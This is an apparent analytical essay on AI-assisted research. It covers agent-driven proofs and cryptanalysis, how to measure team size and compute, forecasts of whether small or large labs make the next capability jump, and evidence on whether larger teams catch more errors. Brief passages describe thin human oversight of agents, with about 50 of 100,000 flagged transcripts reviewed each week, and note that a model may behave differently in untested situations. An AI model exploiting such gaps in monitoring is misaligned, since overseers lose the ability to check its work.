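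The classification of finite simple groups was a bigger job. It lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits mathematical and engineering contributors separately, and most of the 31 people were engineers.

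The project found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, two experts on the classification worked with Axiom on a new theorem to close that gap. Agents found the error, but the company still turned to specialists when it could no longer rely on the published proof.

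Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher worked with several agents to find a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The researcher was not an expert in this type of cryptography and mainly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Two agents found the main idea together. One had dismissed it as infeasible, but the other worked out how to use it.

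The last case comes from outside the large labs. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured a property of polynomials. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the start-up's research system found a proof and then improved the result twice. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote a shorter explanation for other experts.

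### Small teams with a large lab's models

Anthropic built the models in three of the four cases, and none of those models was publicly available at the time. Two of the projects took place inside Anthropic, so they are examples of small teams in a large lab, like the Google team that developed the Transformer. Physical Superintelligence is a separate company, but its result depended on Anthropic giving it a model that most of its competitors did not have. Axiom built AxiomProver itself, although a system that organises agents can run on another developer's model.

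Outsiders can't easily tell how much a start-up adds to the model it uses. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what the start-up's system contributed compared with the model. He was also surprised that OpenAI had not included the conjecture in a large release of AI results a few weeks earlier, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If it had, the start-up got further on this problem than a large lab, perhaps because of its system, the model or luck. Running the same model without the start-up's system would help to separate these explanations.

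Much smaller projects can also get far with models that anyone can pay for. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to produce, in three days, a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how a single researcher used 16 agents to write a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. The compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer, could build the core of the Linux operating system. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who solved open problems in combinatorics with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

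These examples are evidence that a very small team will produce an important result. They are much weaker evidence about whether a small lab will build the next leading model, because the teams used existing models rather than training their own.

### Why these results were easy to trust

Few people were needed partly because computers could do most of the checking. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program compared the statement with the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs, and found that they matched.

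In another result from the HAWK project's researchers, Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. The attack would take far too much computation to run, so nobody could simply test it. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it worked. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first. The HAWK attack cost about the same to find, but the researchers could run it from start to finish.

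Most safety questions are closer to the AES case, and many are harder. A mathematician can state Fermat's Last Theorem exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of "this model will not deceive its users" that a program could check. Developers can test a model's behaviour in many situations, but it may behave differently in others. They can also ask AI models to review the tests, but then someone has to evaluate those models too.

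Agents help a small research team more than they help a small safety team. If a lab uses agents to produce ten times as many results, and people must judge each result, the checkers' work grows tenfold. A lab that measures only its researchers' output will miss this extra work.

### Fewer people per project

The four projects had no comparison groups, so nobody knows how the same people would have done without AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with comparison groups at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals to develop product ideas during a one-day workshop, alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

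Judges scored proposals from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than proposals from individuals without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, which would move an average proposal to about the 64th percentile. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher, almost the same as individuals with AI. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a more even mix.

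This fits the survey evidence that extra colleagues help mainly when they know something different. The assistant seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a second person would have brought. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top 10%, and breakthroughs depend more on the best results than on the average. The experiment also covered only pairs, lasted a day and evaluated proposals, so it can't show how many people a year-long research project needs.

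*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found smaller teams in a much larger sample of 41.3 million natural science papers. Papers that used AI had 5.57 authors on average, compared with 6.90 for other papers. Most of the gap came from junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 on papers that used AI and 2.89 on other papers, while established scientists averaged 3.58 and 4.01 respectively.

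Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. The 2019 study of team size, which James Evans also worked on, might have led readers to expect these smaller teams to explore more widely. AI seems to draw scientists towards problems with plenty of data, so a team that is small because AI does some of the work may not share whatever advantage small teams had before.

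The comparison doesn't show that AI made the teams smaller. Scientists may use AI more often on computational projects, which need fewer people in a laboratory anyway. Most of the papers used older machine-learning tools, so the study can't show what happens when agents carry out whole tasks. If the decline in junior scientists comes from AI, labs could later have trouble finding experienced people to check the work.

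### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic

Large labs use agents too, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average.

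This is not necessarily a 45-fold rise in useful work. The second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was one-seventh as long as the first. More code may therefore mean more finished work or just longer programs, and someone has to maintain all of it.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the work of building its next AI models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company wants to show the public how far AI is building its own successors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the figure was below 1% in February. According to the same article, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then studied how staff and agents did each kind of task, and a separate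 copy of Claude graded the level of automation.

A task counts as led by AI if the model does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Over 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous. The grades came from the same family of models that did the work, and may be too generous. Counting tasks can also hide which ones matter. If people still choose the experiments and approve the final training run, they may control the outcome while leading only a small share of the tasks.

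Human supervision is already thin compared with the amount of work agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of the most urgent. A project run this way would look efficient if measured by output per staff member, even though people see very little of what its agents do.

### Has compute replaced headcount?

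One response is to measure a team's size by its compute instead of its headcount. The second Fermat run gives some support for this, because it had no researcher, used hundreds more agents and finished about nine times faster. Even the first run was a large team in one sense. At about three-quarters of a word per token, its agents produced some 4.5 billion words, which would take one person typing 40 words a minute more than 900 working years. On this view, a lab with 50 people and a million chips is larger than one with 500 people and 1,000 chips.

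Compute is probably the better measure for jobs that agents can split up and a computer can check, but it is harder to apply to these four cases. The second Fermat run would cost about $80,000 in output tokens, less than 2% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, so by its own spending it was a small project. If we added the compute that Anthropic used to train the model, a high-school student and a national laboratory using the same model would both count as enormous. That makes sense for comparing labs that build models, but much less sense for comparing the teams that use them.

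Compute also doesn't measure how many different ideas a team has. A thousand copies of one model have learned the same things, so they may make the same mistake. The HAWK agents did disagree, and their disagreement led to the attack. But in the AES project, Claude at first concluded that nobody could improve on existing attacks. It reorganised the search to look for new ideas after the researcher told it that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible. More agents with the original instructions might only have reached the same wrong conclusion sooner.

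The number of people per project is therefore still useful, but mainly as a count of the people who choose the problems and judge the answers. It has become a poor measure of how much work a team can do. To measure that, a comparison of AI projects needs at least the compute each project used, the model it used, and whether competitors could use the same model. It should also record how many hours people spent checking the result. The AES project took several hundred hours of checking, and most published accounts don't give a figure.

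## Where should a forecaster expect the next capability jump to start?

Two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree on whether a small lab has a 10% or a 50% chance of making the next capability jump, because the question doesn't specify what counts as a jump, how to measure it or which lab gets the credit. Those choices can change the answer more than most of the evidence does.

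### Writing a question that somebody can settle

A forecaster could measure jumps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch AI's list, the record rose from 144.6 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year. The forecaster could count a model as a jump if it scores at least five points above the trend line through the previous year's records. That is about four months of progress and more than the uncertainty on a single score, which is usually two or three points either way.

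By that rule there was no jump in those 12 months, because all nine record models are within about two points of a straight line between the first and the last. Seven of the nine came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, so a forecaster who relied only on this list would give small labs very little chance.

Pretraining loss can give a different answer. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training:

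loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At the 2025 pace, a 22-point gain would take about a year and a half, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. o3 might therefore count as a jump in a forecasting question that used the index, but it would not in one that used loss.

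Loss also misses slower gains of this kind. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models with downloadable weights that had the same loss. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models. Benchmarks can miss gains too. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on most of its measures, but not on one built from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

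The choice of who gets the credit can reverse the answer. The table applies two rules to three well-known advances.

| Advance | Source of the central idea | First to make it work at scale |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Bell Labs, part of a large company | Three people at a university |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Eight people at Google | OpenAI, then a small lab, on Microsoft's computers |
| o1 (2024) | Nine people at Google, for step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI, by then a large lab |

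Small labs started none of these advances under the first rule and one under the second.

The question also needs a rule for dating a jump, because large labs have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its internal models are included. A jump could therefore happen months before anyone outside the lab can see it.

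A forecaster could use a question such as "By the end of 2027, will a developer with fewer than 500 staff release a model at least five index points above the trend, before any larger developer does?" For a second question, a panel of outside researchers could judge where the main idea came from. Existing markets don't track jumps. In 2025, traders on the prediction site Polymarket bet on which company would have the best model at the end of a month, as ranked by a public leaderboard, but a lab can lead such a ranking for months without making a jump.

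### A worked forecast with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that large labs run 120 research teams, each with a 1% chance a year of a major idea, and small labs run 60 teams, each with a 2% chance. Each group would then produce an average of 1.2 major ideas a year. If every idea led to a jump, small labs would start half of all jumps.

But a small lab may not have the compute to turn its idea into a leading model. Suppose that small labs can scale up only a quarter of their ideas, while large labs scale up all of theirs:

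small labs' share = (60 × 2% × ¼) / (60 × 2% × ¼ + 120 × 1%) = 0.3 / 1.5 = 20%

If jumps arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that the next one comes from a small lab is also 20%. The chance that a small lab makes at least one jump within a year is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. The same formula gives 70% for large labs.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed (invented figures) | Large-lab jumps a year | Small-lab jumps a year | Small labs' share |
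|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.3 | 20% |
| Small labs scale all their ideas | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% |
| Small labs scale a tenth of their ideas | 1.2 | 0.12 | 9% |
| Small-lab teams have a 1% chance each | 1.2 | 0.15 | 11% |
| Small-lab teams have a 4% chance each | 1.2 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Small labs run 40 teams | 1.2 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Small labs run 90 teams | 1.2 | 0.45 | 27% |
| Large labs scale only half of their ideas | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
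| Large labs have ideas twice as often | 2.4 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Large labs scale the ideas that small labs can't | 2.1 | 0.3 | 12.5% |

The formula multiplies the small labs' three factors, so doubling any of them has the same effect, and the least certain factor matters most. A patient researcher could count the teams to within a factor of two. The chance per team is harder to estimate, but the studies of papers found only small effects of team size and didn't compare small labs with large ones, so 1% for both sides is at least as defensible as the 2% in the example.

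Nobody has a good figure for the share of ideas that small labs can scale up. The share could be a tenth if the next jump needs an enormous training run, or nearly all if it needs a few thousand chips. Varying it across that range moves the answer from 9% to 50%, a larger change than any other assumption in the table produces.

The last row shows the effect of the credit rule. If large labs hire the inventors or copy the method, every idea becomes a jump. Small labs still produce half the ideas, but they get credit for only one jump in eight if credit goes to whoever scaled the idea up.

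### The case for the labs with the most compute

The strongest recent evidence that the next jump will start at a large lab is that large labs' own models now help them build the next ones. In 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models and their developers, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

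METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This is only weak evidence against the compute view, because Anthropic can run its newest models on a huge number of chips before anyone else has access to them, and a better model then speeds up the work on its successor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In the worked example, doubling the large labs' idea rate cuts the small labs' share from 20% to 11%.

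METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. That work still depends on people, so a small lab with unusually good researchers has an advantage that a large lab can't match just by buying more chips.

Outsiders can check only part of the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The public part rests on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

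Two LessWrong bloggers read the same trend differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is more relevant to where a jump starts, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If the cause was the same, Anthropic was catching up with a method that OpenAI already had, and AI's help with research explains less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

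OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a set of OpenAI's own code that they had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

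Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would need less than five months to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70, compared with almost three years at the old rate. A forecaster who expects the next jump to come from pretraining therefore has to decide which rate will continue.

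The newer line may be unreliable. OpenAI's loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line is a one-off recovery and will flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape comes from the measurement itself. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, which can't easily explain a bend in 2026, but the small size of the test set is still a fair concern.

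Either way, this evidence favours large labs. Even a one-off recovery needed a company that could afford training runs at the largest scale. Anthropic has now published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. But Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that produced o1 and R1.

### The case for a small group with a new method

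People who expect a small group to overtake the large labs usually think that today's methods are far from the best possible. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, starts from a scenario that was common in AI safety a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks or months. He expects something similar. He thinks that large language models will not reach superintelligence, and that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI will appear suddenly in a world that hasn't prepared for it. He guesses that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, the remaining research could take 30 person-years or less, which a lab of 30 people could finish in a year.

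One objection is that somebody would already have found such a method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that when a technology has a large potential profit, people rarely make sudden breakthroughs that were possible years earlier. His counterexamples, which include wheels on suitcases, are weak because few people were ever paid to improve suitcases, while thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for better ways to build AI.

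His other argument is better. Anyone who expects gradual progress has to name an ingredient that is slow to obtain and will hold progress back. The usual answer is compute, but compute can't be what slows the new method down if the method needs little of it. The logic is sound, but it assumes that such a method exists, which is the disputed point. The best evidence that one does is the human brain, which learns from far less data than any language model.

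Ilya Sutskever makes a related case, and his company depends on it being right. In a late 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that AI was returning to research, "just with big computers". He thinks that models generalise much worse than people do, and that making everything a hundred times bigger won't fix this. He said scaling had led every company to do the same thing, which left more companies than ideas.

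Sutskever also argued that proving an idea takes much less compute than building the best product, and gave AlexNet and the Transformer as examples. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by then, and he said this funded more research than it seemed to, because large labs use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, raised two problems. Outside estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. The Transformer also became important only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, so a lab with 50 ideas and little compute might not know which to back. Sutskever replied that the answer depends on how a lab uses its compute. He conceded that when everyone works within the same paradigm, compute becomes one of the main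 things that set labs apart.

Given that concession, both sides can accept that large labs will make the next jump if it extends current methods, and they mainly disagree about whether it will. Since the interview, OpenAI's pretraining has improved faster than it had in years. This counts against the idea that scaling would bring little further progress, although Sutskever had allowed that a different recipe might make it productive again.

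*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also gives the compute view some support. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of each year's public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The design ideas that a few clever people might have therefore contributed less than collecting and filtering text. But the experiments were small, and all the designs were variations on the same basic approach, so the results can't show what an entirely new approach would do.

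A forecaster can weight the competing views by how likely each is. Suppose, as in the worked example, that small labs would start half of the jumps that come from cheap new methods and 9% of the others. If the next jump has a 20% chance of coming from a cheap new method, the chance that a small lab starts it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 9%, or about 17%. If the chance of a cheap new method is 50%, the small labs' chance rises to about 30%. Even a forecaster who thinks that Byrnes is probably wrong should therefore not put the small labs' chance close to zero.

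### How sudden were earlier jumps, and how fast did others follow?

In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published a study of sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. It found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the steamship *Great Eastern*. The list overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers picked many of the trends after somebody suspected a jump.

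AlexNet doesn't come close to that threshold. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 15.3% in 2012, about four years of progress in one. A forecaster waiting for a jump as large as the atomic bomb would have missed the best-known advance in modern AI.

Most of these ten projects needed a great deal of money, but one didn't. In 1986 two researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory discovered a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at about 35 kelvin, then a record. Within a year, university groups in Alabama and Houston had made a related ceramic that did so at 93 kelvin, and AI Impacts counts this second material as the jump. The idea came from a small team in a very large company, and small teams elsewhere developed it into the jump because testing a new ceramic was cheap. If testing a new AI method is equally cheap,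 small labs could do the same.

Followers in AI also catch up quickly. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after seeing that the approach worked. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that models with downloadable weights took about three months on average to match the best closed models. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic took about a year to repeat OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, the lag can be much longer when the leader keeps its method secret.

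The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls for everyone. If the two gains that Patel and Han measured multiply, a developer using only public designs and data in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute required in 2019 to reach the same level. A small lab can therefore repeat an old jump with much less compute. To make a new jump, it has to be first, and it may have only a few months before a large lab copies the idea and trains a bigger model with it.

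Labs act as if even hints about their work could help competitors. Anthropic redacted METR's report for that reason, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing loss figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Because others catch up quickly, where a jump starts is a poor guide to who will lead a year later. Compute should get more weight in forecasting who will lead than in forecasting where the jump will start.

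### What should change the forecast

The most useful sign in favour of small labs would be a new training method whose results improve smoothly as compute grows tenfold and then tenfold again. OpenAI had a curve like that before it built GPT-3. Stronger evidence would be a small lab reaching frontier scores with a small fraction of the usual compute, or several large labs dropping their own plans and copying its method.

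Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that a small lab will make the next jump, which is odds of one to four, and judges such a result three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The odds become three to four, or 43%. Funding rounds should change the forecast much less, because investors have already given billions of dollars to labs that had released nothing.

A forecaster should watch whether OpenAI's loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year. If it passes 0.70 on schedule and new abilities appear there, the compute view's prediction will have been correct. If the loss levels off, gw's explanation of a one-off recovery becomes more likely. Repeating METR's assessment at another large lab would also help, because a similar speed-up there would be harder to explain as Anthropic catching up.

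Access to the best models also matters. Physical Superintelligence found its proof with an unreleased Anthropic model, and other small labs depend on similar arrangements or on public releases. If the large labs start keeping their strongest models to themselves for a year instead of a few months, a forecaster should give small labs a lower chance, even if their researchers are as good as ever.

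## Do more people catch more errors?

Whichever lab makes the next capability jump will also have to find the faults in what it built. A large lab has more people to look for faults, but they also make more mistakes in total, and each may leave the checking to someone else. The typhoon-mapping experiment showed both effects in teams of strangers who worked together for an hour. Research papers and software have much longer records, because journals announce retractions and programmers log who changed each file.

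### Do larger teams have fewer papers withdrawn?

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the work reliable, often because of misconduct. Sharma (2020), in *Patterns of retractions from 1981-2020*, grouped 12,231 retracted papers by number of authors and concluded that smaller teams have more retractions. Single authors wrote 13.3% of these papers, pairs 13.9%, teams of three to five 42.3% and teams of six to ten 25.7%, leaving about 5% for larger teams.

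These shares prove little, because Sharma did not count how many papers teams of each size had published. In the 2019 study of team size, groups of more than ten wrote only about 2% of all papers. If that figure held here, they would have more than twice their expected share of retractions, the opposite of what Sharma concluded. The figure is probably higher here, because large teams have become more common and journals issued three-quarters of these retractions after 2010. One 2011 conference also accounts for 760 of the retracted papers, which had three authors each on average.

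Maddi, Monneau and colleagues (2023), in *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science*, compared retracted papers with papers that journals had not retracted. They started from 93,563 papers discussed on PubPeer, a website for anonymous comments on published research, of which 4,513 had been retracted. Papers with more authors at first seemed more likely to be retracted, but the association reversed when the researchers controlled for field, because biomedicine has both long author lists and many retractions. If they used natural logarithms, doubling the number of authors was associated with 45% higher odds of retraction before controlling for field and open access, and 18% lower odds afterwards.

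But every paper in this sample had already attracted a comment, often from a reader who suspected a problem. The result therefore applies only to papers that have drawn comments, and large teams may be better at defending their papers as well as at writing sound ones.

The same group later drew a random sample of a million publications for *The Retraction Gender Gap* (Maddi, Guaspare-Cartron and colleagues, 2025). They found that journals were more likely to retract papers by teams of three to ten people than papers by single authors or larger teams. In Retraction Watch's *Do men or women retract more?* (2025), the researchers suggested that medium-sized teams may have unclear roles, which leaves gaps in oversight. That is plausible, but they had no data on who did what.

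Evidence from computer science, the field closest to AI, adds little. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) compares the retraction rate at each number of participants and reports that the rate might fall as the number rises. But only about three to twelve computer science papers in 10,000 are retracted, so a group size needs roughly one to three thousand papers before even one retraction is likely. Few of the largest group sizes can have that many, so most of them would have a rate of zero however reliable their papers were, and that alone could produce the reported decline.

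Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) made a more careful comparison in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*. They matched each of 611 retracted papers and 2,226 corrected ones with the papers printed just before and after it in the same journal, so differences between journals, fields or years can't explain the results. They were testing an idea they call peer control, that colleagues who can criticise one another will catch mistakes and deter fraud. If the idea is right, papers with more authors should have fewer retractions and more corrections. Papers with more authors did have more corrections, but they were no more or less likely to be retracted.

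Fanelli and colleagues treat a correction as a sign of integrity, because authors usually volunteer it and nobody punishes them for leaving a small mistake alone. A larger team has more people who might notice a mistake and insist on reporting it. But a paper with 20 authors also tends to contain more work, and more names and affiliations to misprint, so it may have more errors to correct.

The researchers also compared countries to test for the effects of policy and mutual criticism. Authors were less likely to have a paper retracted if they worked in countries with legal or institutional rules for handling misconduct. The same was true of authors in the United States and the United Kingdom, which the researchers grouped together because academics there are thought to value criticism over respect for authority. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few countries to separate the effect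 of policy from that of culture. Still, where authors worked predicted retractions, while the number of authors did not.

A very short author list can still be a warning when a study obviously needed more people. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* treats three or fewer authors as suspicious, especially when a trial claims to have run at several hospitals, because such a trial would normally have at least a statistician, an epidemiologist and a medical scientist as authors.

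### A retraction needs a flaw and somebody who finds it

Retractions record only the flaws that somebody found and a journal acted on. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, counted 890 retractions for fraud among 21.2 million articles published from 1973 to 2011, or about one in 24,000. They cite an analysis of 21 surveys, which estimated that 2% of scientists had committed research fraud at least once. Most fraudulent papers therefore probably remain in the literature, and many honest mistakes must too.

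The retraction rate is the product of two numbers:

retraction rate = share of papers with a serious flaw × share of those flaws that lead to a retraction

Small teams' papers could be wrong twice as often as large teams' papers and still be retracted at the same rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of small teams' papers have a serious flaw and 5% of those flawed papers are retracted, while 2% of large teams' papers have a serious flaw and 10% of those are retracted. Both groups then have a retraction rate of 0.2%. It is plausible that flaws in large teams' papers are caught more often, because those papers draw more citations and so probably have more readers.

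Detection also changes over time. In Steen and colleagues' data, journals took 49.8 months on average to retract papers published up to 2002 and 23.8 months to retract later ones. The data exaggerate this drop, because the slowest retractions of recent papers had not happened yet. But journals also began to retract papers for new reasons, such as plagiarism and publishing the same work twice. Teams grew over the same decades, so a study that ignored dates could mistake the effect of stricter journals for an effect of team size.

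A few people can also distort retraction counts. Two researchers and their associates accounted for about a quarter of all articles retracted in 2011. Fanelli and colleagues included only one paper per author to avoid this problem, which is another reason to trust their result more than the raw counts. The best available evidence shows no clear effect of adding authors to a paper on whether a journal later retracts it.

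### Software files that many people change

Errors are better recorded in software, because programmers have to fix serious bugs and each fix shows which file contained the bug. The writer Eric Raymond argued that open-source software benefits when many people look at it: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus' Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested the law on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They traced security flaws reported after release to the files that programmers had to repair, and compared those files with the record of who had changed each file beforehand. Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), repeats the analysis and extends it to the programming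 language PHP and the network tool Wireshark.

| Project | Files changed by | Share of those files with a security flaw | Share of all files with a security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Nine or more developers | 44.4% | 3% |
| PHP | Nine or more developers | 42.3% | 6% |
| Wireshark | Six or more developers | 13.7% | 3% |

In the kernel, 2.9% of the files with fewer than nine developers had a security flaw, and files with nine or more were about 15 times as likely to have one. But only about 60 of the 10,454 files had that many developers, and they accounted for 9.5% of the flawed files. A cutoff of four developers would include 53% of the flawed files, while files without a known flaw had 2.2 developers on average.

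Developers also changed the flawed files more often, 14.2 times on average compared with 4.0 for the others, and every change is a chance to add a mistake. Important files probably attract more attackers and security researchers, so people may find a larger share of their flaws. Retractions raise the same difficulties. Meneely found one pattern that fits poor coordination better. Flawed files were more often shared by two groups of developers who otherwise did not work on the same code.

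Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, studied a much larger organisation. Several thousand engineers had worked on Microsoft's Windows Vista. The researchers used eight measures to describe the organisation behind each of Vista's 3,404 binaries, the files of finished code that a computer runs. These included how many engineers had worked on the binary, how many of them had since left the company, and the lowest level of the hierarchy at which one manager's staff had made at least three-quarters of the changes.

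They then used the measures to predict which binaries would fail most in the six months after release. Of the binaries they marked as likely to fail, 86.2% did (precision), and these made up 84.0% of all failure-prone binaries (recall).

| What the prediction used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
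| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Microsoft could therefore have learned more about future failures from its staff records than from the number of bugs it had already found. But the prediction combined all eight measures, so it doesn't show how much the number of engineers mattered by itself. It also doesn't show that reorganising the staff would have prevented any failures, because managers may have sent more engineers to the most troublesome binaries.

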